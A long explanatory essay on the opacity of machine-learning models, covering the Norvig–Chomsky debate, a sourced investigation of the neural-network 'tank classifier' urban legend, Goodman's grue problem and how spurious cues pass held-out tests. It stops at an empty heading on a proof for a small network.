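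Søgaard suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, and he gives good reasons for it. But his claim that size is *sufficient* for opacity seems too strong. A big city's telephone directory contains a million numbers, yet everybody knows how to get from a name to a number, because each lookup uses only one entry. Size makes a model opaque when many of its parameters affect the same answer, as they normally do in a neural network.

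### "But you can print out every number"

Some people think it is a mistake to call neural networks "black boxes", because every parameter and every calculation from input to output can be inspected. Søgaard makes this case by comparing a network with a doctor, Mary. By chance, all of Mary's patients with sleep apnea, a breathing disorder, have had bushy eyebrows. When Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, comes to her with sleep problems, she diagnoses sleep apnea. Eric suspects that she based the diagnosis on his eyebrows. Mary can't find out by introspection, because people are often wrong about their own reasons, and no brain scanner can provide the exact computation. A network's computation could in theory be printed out in full, so Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than humans.

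This is partly right. If Mary were a network, Eric could have someone edit the eyebrows out of his photograph and run her again with everything else unchanged, as many times as necessary, which nobody can do with a doctor who has already met him.

But someone can know every number in a computation without knowing the rule behind it. Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist", Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. She may still not know that the first value explains the second, or what would have happened if the first had been 0.7. Real people can't even get as far as Susan, because checking a long program line by line could, as Creel notes, take more than a human lifetime. And tracing one input all the way through a network would show how the network handled that input, which could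 be a poor guide to how it handles the next one.

Søgaard wouldn't deny most of this, because he also says that the computation inside a network is too complex for people to grasp. The disagreement is largely about whether "transparent" should mean that people can look inside a network or that they understand what they see. *Seeing without knowing*, an article about holding algorithms to account, criticises treating the two as equivalent. Being able to look inside helps people find out where a learned rule will fail, mainly because it lets them run experiments.

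### Random, complicated and unpredictable systems

It's easy to mix up opacity with a few other things that often accompany it.

Opacity is different from randomness. A program that draws lottery numbers is random, but anyone can understand how it works, including why nobody can guess the numbers. Trained image classifiers usually give the same answer every time they get the same picture, without anyone being able to say why. Chatbots often pick the next word by chance from among the likely ones. Developers can switch this off, but doing so doesn't make the model easier to understand.

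A system can be opaque even if its rules are simple. Beisbart mentions the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next round if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules are easy to learn, but people find it very difficult to understand how they produce the patterns that appear after many rounds.

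A system can be opaque even when its output is easy to predict, so opacity is different from the unpredictability of the Game of Life, which is hard to predict without running it. For example, a girl who was supposed to tell salt from sugar by taste went by the blue jar instead. Her father could predict her answers at home perfectly, since she was always right, but he didn't know her rule and had no idea that he didn't know it. Learned systems with high test scores are often like this, and a high score gives people little reason to ask what rule the system uses.

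### Handshakes

Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* gives an example of what a person gains from an explanation. When the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice who attends shakes hands with every other. If n justices attend, how many handshakes are there? One answer is a table that lists the number of handshakes for each value of n.

| Justices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
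|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

Another answer is that each of the n justices shakes hands with n − 1 others, but this counts every handshake twice, so the total is

h = n(n − 1)/2

The court has at most nine justices, so the table and the formula give the same answer in every possible case. Norvig says they express exactly the same theory. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45, while the table has no entry for ten. The reasoning behind the formula is also useful elsewhere, such as for counting the handshakes between two hockey teams after a game.

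A clever reader could extend the table by noticing that the entries go up by 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. This gives 45 as well, but the pattern alone is a weak reason to believe it. Here is another formula:

h = n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)…(n − 9)

For every n from 0 to 9, one of the factors in the added part is zero, so the formula matches the whole table. For ten justices, it gives 3,628,845 handshakes. A person has to know what the numbers represent to rule the formula out. So a formula isn't automatically better than a table, but the argument about who shakes hands with whom does extend safely to the tenth justice.

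Training a learned system is like fitting a formula to the table without that argument. The formula can fit perfectly for nine justices or fewer, but someone who can't read it can't tell what it does at ten.

### Chomsky's complaint and Norvig's reply

Norvig wrote his essay in response to the linguist Noam Chomsky. At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Chomsky said that much of the statistical work on language relies on a strange notion of success, which "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data." He said he knew of nothing like it in the history of science. In a lecture the year before, he had compared such work to studying how bees communicate by filming swarms and analysing the videos statistically to predict what the bees would do next. He said that real bee scientists do intricate experiments under highly artificial conditions.

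*Straw men and Bee Science*, a Language Log post by a linguist who took courses from Chomsky, separates the complaint that science should explain and not merely predict from the complaint that it should experiment and not merely observe. The post seriously weakens the second complaint. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, began that work because a scientist using elaborate laboratory apparatus had concluded that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch had watched them among brightly coloured flowers and didn't believe it. His student Martin Lindauer compiled a detailed record of 25 days in the life of a single bee. This work differs greatly from Chomsky's picture of bee science, although the researchers did collect their observations to test explanations, which Chomsky says the statisticians fail to do.

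Norvig agrees with critics that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time. But he argues that people can learn about it by studying where it succeeds and fails and how its performance changes with the amount of data. Koehn and Knowles found in this way that neural translators can produce fluent but wrong translations of unfamiliar text, without having a readable rule for any of the systems.

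That is knowledge about a model, but Chomsky was asking for knowledge about language. Norvig's best evidence on this point concerns a pair of sentences from 1957. Chomsky observed that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, though no English speaker had come across either. He took this as a reason to think that word statistics couldn't account for grammar. Fernando Pereira later trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned the grammatical sentence a probability 200,000 times higher than the other. To make sure that Chomsky's sentence hadn't got into the training data, Norvig trained a cruder model on books published between 1800 and 1954, and the ratio was still about 10,000.

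So the statistics of ordinary text do contain information that separates these two sentences, which Chomsky's argument had seemed to rule out. This is a real finding about language, but it doesn't explain why one of the sentences is grammatical. Norvig accepts Chomsky's better argument, that a model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words can't match "she" with "fiddles" if enough repetitions of "ever" separate them. But this shows the limits of only one type of statistical model.

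Norvig also argues that a simple rule may be appealing because it leaves out the facts. His example is "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of English text, "cie" is almost three times as common as "cei", because of words such as "science" and "society". By his calculation, "I before E" on its own is right about 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers this to about 75%. A table with the probability of every four-letter sequence would be far more accurate than either rule, though Norvig admits that it would offer no concise insight into how spelling works.

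In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his profession. Most statisticians assume that a fairly simple process produced their data, and use the data to fill in its details. A minority use whatever complicated function predicts well and don't claim that it resembles the real process. Breiman defended the minority. He argued that if nature doesn't work the way the simple model assumes, the conclusions people draw are about the model and not about nature. For complex problems, many different models often fit about equally well, so a person who picks the readable one may get the wrong explanation.

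Norvig and Chomsky don't fully answer each other. Norvig shows that statistical models describe language better than Chomsky's rules and that people can use them to test claims about language. Chomsky can reply that someone still has to explain language.

Nielsen thinks that better explanations are worth looking for and that the models can help. He compares statistical translation to the proof of the four-colour theorem, since both offer explanations of a sort. The translation system turns "bonjour" into "hello" because the two have nearly always appeared together, and the proof shows that the theorem is true by going through the cases. A pragmatist might accept these explanations, and a traditionalist might go back to pencil and paper. Nielsen wants researchers to ask what ordinary explanations have that these lack, then try to extract it from the models. Perhaps they could find verbs and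 nouns as patterns in the numbers of a statistical language model, or even units of grammar that no linguist has described.

As far as he knew in 2015, this hadn't happened in linguistics. His closest example came from physics. Hod Lipson and his collaborators had written algorithms that infer laws of motion and conserved quantities, such as energy, from raw observations of a mechanical system. They had analysed only simple systems, but the output was an equation that a physicist could read, check and apply to new cases, much like the handshake formula.

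### Teaching us nothing and being unsafe

Peng (2017) makes the complaint about insight most bluntly in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, claiming that developing such models teaches people nothing about the data or the process behind them. The spelling and grammar examples suggest this is an exaggeration. Even if it were true, it would be a different complaint from saying the models are unsafe to rely on.

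The handshake table provides very little insight, but it is perfectly safe to use for nine justices or fewer. An explanation can provide insight and still be unsafe to rely on. Norvig praises the insight provided by the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume, even though the law ignores the true movements of individual molecules. An engineer who trusted it at very high pressures would get wrong answers.

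The two complaints also call for different remedies. A linguist who wants to know how language works will be dissatisfied with an opaque translator even if it never makes a mistake. A hospital that uses the translator for its leaflets doesn't need a theory of language, but it does need good reason to expect that the next leaflet will be translated correctly. An explanation could provide that reason, as the argument about handshakes does for a tenth justice, which is probably why people tend to treat the two complaints as one. Testing might also provide it, but that is a separate question.

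Peng also raises the problem of accountability, which neither insight nor accuracy would solve. People have ways to hold a human decision-maker accountable, but when a learned system makes a bad decision, he sees no general agreement on whether to blame the company that sold it, the developers who wrote the code or the data scientists who built the model. The applicant with the low credit score could face this problem even if the bank published its formula.

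## The tank classifier story and what is known of its origin

People who warn about opaque systems often tell a story about a US Army project to detect camouflaged enemy tanks with a neural network. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, told the best-known version in 2008. In his version, researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each group and tested it on the other half, and it classified all 100 test photographs correctly.

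The Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs and soon returned it, because it did no better than guessing. The tank photographs turned out to have been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The weather is a spurious cue. The held-out test did not detect it because the held-out photographs came from the same cloudy and sunny days as the training photographs. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never found an original source for the story, and others who looked also failed. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected more than twenty versions from 1992 to 2017 and concluded that the events never happened as usually told.

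### How the versions differ

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart included the story in a 1992 article. They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s. Neil Fraser (1998) put a version on the web, and a lecturer at Rice University used one in a computing course in 2002. Gordon Rugg included it in a statistics textbook in 2007. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told it on video in 2011, and Blay Whitby included it in a beginner's guide to AI in 2012.

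| Version | Setting | What the network went by | How the mistake came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | The army, early days of the perceptron | Shadows (tanks in sunshine) | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Fraser, 1998 | The Pentagon, 1980s | Colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon ordered new photographs |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | The US military, 1991 Gulf War | Clear publicity photographs against fuzzy spy photographs | Robot tanks shot at everything or at nothing |
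| Rugg, 2007 | NATO researchers | Sunny Arizona against the grey winter steppe | A demonstration for the military went wrong |
| Minsky, 2011 | A US research institution | Two rolls of film, developed differently | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | A research team | Angle of the shadows, morning against afternoon | The network detected a tank that was completely hidden behind a sand dune |

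Few versions give a number of photographs, and those that do usually give 200. In some, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and in one, real tanks from plywood ones. Chris Brew recalled in 2017 that in 1984 he had heard a version about pigeons.

The lesson also differs between versions. In Yudkowsky's, a test gives false confidence, but in the one Dennis Polis published in 2012, the test exposes the problem because the network fails the first time anyone tries it on other photographs.

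These differences don't prove that the story is false, since people garble true stories too. Branwen's better argument is that a garbled true story can usually be traced to its source. For example, according to a popular tale, the organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. The real proposal, from 1955, was for ten people to study AI for two months, and it said they could make a significant advance on one or more problems. The tale is wrong, but anyone can look up the document behind it. The citations for the tank story end with the Dreyfuses or somebody more recent.

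### The Philco tank detector

At least one team built a tank detector early enough to have started the story. In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, Kanal and Randall (1964) described a program for detecting "complex targets" in aerial photographs. They worked for the electronics company Philco in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania.

Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, explains how the program worked. It reduced each photograph to a grid of 32 by 32 points, each either on or off. Each of 24 units then computed a weighted sum of these points and gave a yes or no. A final unit combined the 24 answers to determine whether the picture contained a tank. According to Liu, a statistical formula set the weights of the 24 units, while the final unit learned from its mistakes. Laveen Kanal, however, later remembered using statistical methods for the weights at every level.

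To get from shades of grey to on and off, the program used a Laplace filter, which compares each point with its neighbours. In a common version of this filter, the result for a point is

L = 4c − (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄)

where c is the brightness of the point and the n's are the brightnesses of the points above, below, left and right. Suppose a point has a brightness of 90 and its neighbours have 50, 50, 50 and 90. Then L is 360 − 240, or 120. If the whole picture is 40 units brighter, the point has 130 and its neighbours have 90, 90, 90 and 130, so L is 520 − 400, which is 120 again. In a patch of even brightness, L is zero, however bright the patch is.

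In a 1962 report that Branwen quotes, the Philco team wrote that the filtering operation "eliminates absolute brightness scale". A network trained on pictures filtered this way can't easily use their overall brightness, so it probably couldn't have made the mistake in Minsky's version, where one roll of film came out darker than the other.

The filter doesn't rule out the Dreyfuses' version, though, because sunshine casts shadows, and the filter picks out jumps in brightness such as a shadow's edge. The 120 in the example could come from the edge of a tank or of a tree's shadow. Branwen has a separate reason to doubt that shadows were the problem: the photographs in the 1964 paper seem to have been taken in similar light. But he puts this cautiously, and the evidence isn't strong enough to support his claim that the Philco work could not have had the fault in the story.

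Kanal wrote about the project in 1991, in the foreword to a book on neural networks, and didn't mention any failure. He said the method had worked well enough in practice that the Army agency funding the previously unclassified project classified its final reports. The funding the agency had promised his team then went to a group working on optical filtering.

One of the builders recalled this nearly thirty years later. The secrecy suggests that the Army thought the results valuable, but it doesn't show that the detector worked on photographs from other places or days.

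### Fredkin's objection

In February 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where somebody presented a "random net" that could learn to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without tanks on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

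Fredkin didn't claim that anybody had checked. Branwen points out that Fredkin had raised the objection publicly and was well connected in a small field, so he would probably have heard if somebody had proved him right.

The email describes a memory from fifty years earlier, but it fits what else is known about Fredkin. In the early 1960s, he ran a company in Los Angeles that worked on computer imaging, much of it for the military, so he had reason to attend such a talk.

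The weather in the story is also weak evidence that it grew out of Fredkin's remark. The tanks are in sunshine in Fredkin's account, in the Dreyfuses' version, and in every other version in Branwen's collection from before 1998 that gives the weather for both groups. The first version with tanks under cloud is Fraser's. The evidence is weak because there were only two options, sun or cloud, and the early storytellers may have copied one another.

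### From a question to a legend

Branwen suggests that Fredkin was listening to Kanal and Randall. Nobody at the talk could say whether the flaw he raised was real, but somebody thought it was an excellent point and repeated it. After a few retellings, people were describing the possible flaw as an actual one. The Philco team couldn't easily answer the rumour because the Army had classified their results. Later storytellers had to explain how the researchers discovered the flaw and why one set of pictures was brighter, so they invented explanations. Eventually a version reached Hubert Dreyfus, who made it famous.

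Only part of this is on record.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Philco built a tank detector | Documented in the 1964 paper |
| Fredkin suggested at a talk that a net was detecting brightness | His own recollection in 2013 |
| The talk was about Philco's detector | Inferred |
| Nobody could answer him | Inferred |
| People repeated the question until it became a fact | Inferred |
| The Army classified the results | Kanal's recollection in 1991 |
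| Secrecy allowed the rumour to spread | Inferred |
| Storytellers changed the details | Documented from 1992 onwards |
| Hubert Dreyfus published the story | Documented in 1992 |
| His version is the main source of later ones | Partly documented, because some writers quote him |

The most important guess is that the talk Fredkin heard was about Philco's work. Fredkin didn't name the speaker or the company. He remembered a random net and two pictures of a field, while Philco had aerial photographs and a network designed with statistics. Either he misremembered the details or the talk was about someone else's work.

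Secrecy didn't keep the Philco team from publishing for long, either. In 1968, Kanal and Randall published an article with T. J. Harley on the automatic screening of aerial images. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints it. In his foreword, Kanal said the article set out the arguments for their approach.

The story probably circulated before the Dreyfuses wrote it down. One of Branwen's readers remembers hearing it from a university lecturer in 1990. On 8 November 1991, the BBC broadcast a similar story in an episode of *The Machine That Changed the World*, and Branwen infers from the broadcast that Hubert Dreyfus was already telling it.

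In their 1992 article, the brothers called it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being research on neural networks. The same year, Hubert Dreyfus told the story in almost the same words in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, but he left out "the legend of", as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Anyone who read only the book would have taken the story for history. The 1972 edition, *What Computers Can't Do*, doesn't contain the story.

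But Dreyfus can't be the only source of the popular version, because he gave no number of photographs and didn't mention the Pentagon. Fraser's version, ten years before Yudkowsky's, already has the 200 photographs, the half that the researchers kept back and the Pentagon's own test. Branwen says the image counts in the 1964 paper match the story. If this isn't a coincidence, the number must have reached Fraser without going through Dreyfus.

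Minsky's version is closer to Fredkin's, because his perceptron measures only the total amount of light. In the same video, he described a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores himself and found that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell the two apart. But he gave no name, place or date for the tank story.

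### Other secret projects

Kaufman gives a few reasons to think somebody made the story up. Even the earliest sources call it a legend or possibly apocryphal. The story lets people feel superior to the experts, which should make them suspicious. Many people would have worked on such a project, yet none has come forward to say what really happened. Kaufman also argued at first that the project must have taken place only five to ten years before 1992, but withdrew this when a reader pointed him to the 1964 paper.

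Branwen likewise argues that if some other military project had been the source, its reports should have turned up by now, and some reports have turned up since. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) uses declassified CIA papers to describe a secret attempt, from 1963 to 1966, to turn perceptron software into a tool for interpreting spy photographs. A contract document among them, from January 1966, lists four other target recognisers for the Army and the Air Force, including the Tactical Target Recognizer. According to the document, every system so far had "serious deficiencies" for practical use.

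So Philco had rivals, and Fredkin may have heard one of them. O'Connor also says that nobody had previously published any record of the intelligence agencies' Perceptron trial, so it went unreported for more than fifty years. An embarrassing failure could have gone unreported too. The lack of records is therefore weaker evidence against the story than Kaufman and Branwen suggest.

Still, nothing O'Connor quotes from the period is about a network that learned the weather. The CIA's planners worried in 1963 that somebody had to standardise the scale and orientation of a picture before these machines could deal with it. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a declassified technical report, describes one attempt to solve this, a system whose measurements of reconnaissance photographs changed little when the image moved or turned. At the Stanford Research Institute,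 Duda and Munson (1967), in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, reported on a photographic process that removed the shades of grey from aerial pictures and left solid outlines, which might make them easier for a recognition machine to handle. Some engineers clearly understood that raw brightness could be a nuisance, which makes the mistake in the story a little less likely, though not impossible.

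At least one military target recogniser was deliberately used to detect clouds. In *Density Discrimination for Printer Utilization Study*, Manevitz, Edie and Sebestyen tested an existing device on Air Force film to see if it could measure cloud cover. It gave a measurement for 70% of the frames, to an accuracy of 15%. There is no evidence that this is connected to the tank story, although it's easy to imagine somebody confusing the two.

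Liu also found a possible source in a 2018 book by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, which describes a talk by the computer vision researcher Takeo Kanade. According to Sejnowski, Kanade's program for his 1974 dissertation could find a tank in one image but not in others where the tank's position and the lighting were different. Liu checked the dissertation and found only face recognition, and Kanade's list of publications included nothing about tanks. Even if Sejnowski is right, Kanade's program couldn't handle a change in lighting, which is different from learning to detect the lighting instead of the tank.

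Fredkin's remark is therefore the best-supported origin of the story. There is no independent evidence that any army's network learned to distinguish weather instead of tanks. Branwen calls the usual story "definitely not real". That is slightly too strong, because much of the research was secret, but the story is very probably false.

### Whether to go on telling it

Fraser thought it hardly mattered if the story was apocryphal, because it perfectly illustrated the biggest problem with neural networks. In a 2003 technical report, David Gerhard similarly called the story probably apocryphal but the difficulty real. This view has some merit. A teacher can use the tanks to show students in a minute why they should ask what else differs between two sets of pictures, and students remember it. Teachers often invent examples, and the reasoning is just as good whether or not the events happened.

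People keep presenting this example as fact. Linda Null and Julie Lobur described a tank-detecting network in a 2003 computing textbook, then said that the US military had carried out a research project "exactly like the one we just described". The passage remained in a later edition. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists "Image Classification of Battle Tanks" as Incident 29. One of the three reports attached to the entry is Branwen's essay, which argues that the incident probably never happened.

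Branwen noticed a newer example of the same process. In 2016, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people could detect the fault. By June 2017, another writer was describing it as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, partly because it doesn't show how common or serious such mistakes are. In most versions, the network goes from perfect to useless, and people who have heard only this may expect every spurious cue to have such a dramatic effect. Researchers who build tools for finding these mistakes can't use the story either, because they need real systems to test their tools on.

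Branwen also worries that the story makes people complacent. In his view, it suggests that neural networks are toys whose failures are funny and can be explained by looking through the photographs. This argument is less convincing, because Yudkowsky told the same story to make people more worried about AI, and there is no obvious reason to think that most listeners find it reassuring. Branwen also argues that a badly chosen goal is more dangerous than badly collected data. He may be right, but that is a reason to teach about goals as well as data.

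Knowing the story may not prevent the mistake. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who clearly knew it, wrote that his own project on recognising insects had made "exactly the same mistake".

A real case is safer for teaching than a story labeled as a legend, because the label can be lost when the story is retold. Many people who tell the tank story do call it a legend. The documentation for SANN's *Tanks A Lot!*, a programming example with small robot tanks, introduces a version from the Reagan years as an urban myth. The Dreyfuses also called the story a legend, but within the year Hubert Dreyfus's own book included it without that label.

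## Why a wrong rule can pass every test

A test can distinguish between two rules only if it includes a case where they give different answers. The tank network probably never existed, but its mistake is possible. In the usual version of the story, it got a perfect score on its held-out test because every photograph in the collection fitted two rules equally well, one about tanks and one about the weather.

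### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word *grue* to show how general this problem is. Suppose somebody has examined many emeralds before a certain time t, and all of them were green. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue.

Every emerald in the notebook is then grue as well as green. The notes support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the first new emerald after t would be green under the first statement and blue under the second. Anyone could invent more words like this, each leading to its own prediction.

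Whether a word's definition has to mention a time depends on which words a person starts with. For someone who starts with "green" and "blue", "grue" is the word that needs a time, which can make it seem rigged. Let *bleen* mean blue for things examined before t and green for everything else. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue for things examined before t and bleen for everything else, so to that person "green" would seem rigged for the same reason.

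Goodman's answer was that people have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue". "Green" is better *entrenched*, so it takes priority when the evidence is equal. This describes how people choose between rules that fit, but it doesn't prove that the next emerald will be green.

In the tank story, "cloudy" is like "grue" because it matched "tank" on every photograph in the collection and stopped matching afterwards. The tank case is harder, because cloudiness is an ordinary property that many people have good reason to predict, while nobody would seriously propose a rule about grue emeralds. A network that starts from random weights also has no history of predictions about tanks that could favor "tank" over "cloudy".

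### Was the network wrong?

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 1992 passage in which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus raised this question just before telling the tank story. When a network gives an unexpected answer, they wrote, one could equally well say that it "has all along been acting on a different definition of 'type'". They compared this to intelligence tests that ask how a sequence continues, where several answers are always possible and most people happen to agree on which is reasonable.

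On this reading, the tank network sorted cloudy pictures from sunny ones without error, including the new photographs. The researchers mistakenly thought it was detecting tanks.

This is right as a description of the training, since the labels were only yes and no, and nothing in them referred to tanks. But a rule can still be wrong for a purpose. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is a spurious cue if people want to classify the birds by their bodies. But the system should use the background if they want to classify the birds by habitat, and the bird's shape is then the spurious cue.

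So a learned rule is wrong if it differs from the intended rule on cases that people will give it. Nobody can determine this from the training data alone, because it depends on the intended use. The weather rule would do no harm in an archive where every tank was photographed under cloud, but it could get soldiers killed by missing a tank on a sunny day.

The Dreyfuses drew a much stronger conclusion. They thought a network would have to share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections and even socialisation to share people's sense of which generalisations are appropriate. This seems to go too far, because a network only has to match people on the cases it will be given. In the star-and-moon experiment, a convolutional design would have been enough to stop the network from relying on position.

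### Four different faults

People tell the tank story to illustrate several mistakes, and it's worth keeping these apart because they respond differently to testing.

A network can fit its training photographs by memorising them. Yudkowsky mentions that the network in his example might have learned only that photo 1 is positive, photo 2 is negative, and so on. Such a network has no rule for classifying a new photograph.

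A wrong rule can also rely on a spurious cue that comes from how people collected the data. In Whitby's version of the tank story, the army used the range in the morning, and the photographer came back after lunch to photograph the same scenes without tanks, from the same angles. The network classified the photos by the angle of the shadows, which correlated with tanks only because of the photographer's timetable.

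A third fault is *leakage*, in which the input carries a trace of the answer. Minsky's version comes close to this. If the laboratory developed the two rolls of film differently because one was the tank roll, then sorting the pictures changed how they looked. A clearer case would be a technician who wrote a small "T" in the corner of every tank photograph.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the picture doesn't show, so a network that uses the ink can score better than any network that uses only the skin. Choosing the system with the highest test score would then mean choosing the wrong one, because the network is supposed to help before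 the doctor has decided, when there may be no ink.

Finally, a wrong rule may rest on a real correlation. The writer Alexander Harrowell tells of a network from the 1980s that was built to find Soviet tanks in reconnaissance photographs but learned to detect good weather instead. The Red Army usually trained in good weather, and the satellite could see the tanks only under a clear sky. Good weather was therefore evidence of tanks, and an analyst might reasonably have used it. But a network that relied on it would miss an attack in the rain.

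| Fault | Tank version | Held-out photographs | New photographs from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Each training photograph stored with its answer | Low score | Low score |
| Cue from the collection | Morning shadows | High score | Low score if the timetable changes |
| Leakage | Film developed differently | High score | Low score if nobody repeats the mistake |
| Real but unwanted correlation | Soviet exercises in good weather | High score | High score until the army changes its habits |

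The last row is the most difficult case because new data collected honestly and independently would still contain the correlation, which comes from the world and not from the researchers. *Navigating Shortcuts* calls such cues "world-induced" and those that arise during data collection "sampling-induced".

### What a hundred correct answers are worth

Suppose the network makes no mistakes on 100 held-out photographs. If its true error rate is p, and each photograph is an independent draw from the same source, the chance of a perfect result is

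(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A model with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 photographs, so a perfect result would not be unusual. With a 3% error rate, the chance is just under 5%. After a perfect result, statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%. With no mistakes on 1,000 photographs, the limit would be about 0.3%.

This is a strong result, but it applies only to photographs collected in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues describe a held-out score as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same source, so it doesn't cover data from other sources.

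The photographs may not be independent samples of the weather either. If all the pictures with tanks were taken on one day and all those without on another, the collection contains many different trees but only two samples of weather. In a place where half the days are cloudy, two days picked at random have different weather half the time. The weather could easily have become a perfect but spurious cue by chance.

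If a network answers "tank" whenever it detects cloud and "no tank" otherwise, its accuracy is the share of photographs that have both cloud and a tank, or neither.

| | Tank, cloudy | Tank, sunny | No tank, cloudy | No tank, sunny | Score of the weather rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Weather unrelated to tanks | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Weather mostly reversed | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30% |

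The rule is the same in every row. It scores 100% in the first row because of how the researchers took their photographs, so we can't use that score to predict how often tanks and clouds will appear together elsewhere.

The 50% score in the second row also depends on half the pictures containing tanks. Suppose that only 1% do, and that 10% of all the pictures are cloudy, with no connection between the two. The weather rule is then right about 89% of the time, mainly because it predicts "no tank" for sunny pictures, and few of those contain tanks. So a useless rule can still score well when the weather no longer helps to identify tanks. A rule that always predicts "no tank" would score 99%.

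Photographs on which the two rules disagree are far more useful for telling them apart than photographs on which they agree. Suppose one network detects tanks and another detects cloud, and each makes random errors at its own task 5% of the time. On a cloudy picture of a tank, both networks answer "tank" 95% of the time, so even a hundred correct answers on such pictures are no evidence of which network produced them. On a sunny picture of a tank, the tank detector is right 95% of the time and the cloud detector 5% of the time. The tank detector is therefore 19 times as likely as the cloud detector to get one sunny picture right, 361 times as likely to get two right, and about six trillion times as likely to get ten right.

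Ten well-chosen photographs are therefore better evidence than a hundred of the usual kind, but someone has to suspect that the weather matters before they can choose them. If the photographer takes all ten sunny tank pictures in the morning, the pictures can't show whether the model learned a rule about tanks or Whitby's rule about shadows.

### Why training often picks the cue

If both rules fit the photographs, training could produce either, but it often produces the one that relies on the cue. A very small program is enough to show one reason why.

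Suppose the program gets two numbers for each photograph. The first is 1 if there is a tank and −1 if there isn't. The second is 3 if the sky is cloudy and −3 if it is sunny. The weather gets bigger numbers because it changes the whole picture, while a camouflaged tank changes only a little of it. The program computes

output = w₁ × tank + w₂ × weather

and should give 1 for a tank and −1 for no tank. Both weights start at zero, and tanks always go with cloud in the training photographs.

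For the first picture of a tank, the output is 0 and the error is 1. Training adds to each weight the product of the error, that weight's input and a step size of 0.05, so w₁ becomes 0.05 and w₂ becomes 0.15. For the next tank picture, the output is 0.05 + 0.45, or 0.5. The error has halved, so the next corrections are half as large. Pictures without tanks lead to the same corrections, because the signs of the inputs and the error both flip. w₁ settles at 0.1 and w₂ at 0.3, and the program gets every photograph exactly right.

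For a tank in sunshine, though, the output is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, which means "no tank". The weather signal is three times as strong as the tank signal, but after training it has nine times the influence. The program responds slightly to tanks, but once the error is zero, further training will not increase w₁.

Real collections usually include some exceptions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when the cue has the advantage in a simple model of this kind:

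s(2a − 1) > c

where s is the strength of the cue, c is the strength of the feature people care about, and a is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label. The two sides match the average sizes of the first corrections to the two weights. In the tank program, s is 3 and c is 1. If cloud and tanks agree in 90% of photographs, the left side is 2.4 and the weather has the advantage. If they agree in 60%, it is 0.6 and the tanks do. When the paper's researchers trained linear models on artificial data, the learned behaviour changed about where this condition said it would.

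In the tiny program, even a few exceptions would eventually correct the rule, because the only weights that fit every photograph exactly are then 1 for tanks and 0 for weather. A large network can instead keep the weather rule and memorise the exceptions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, this makes networks with very many parameters more prone to shortcuts.

### A proof for a small network

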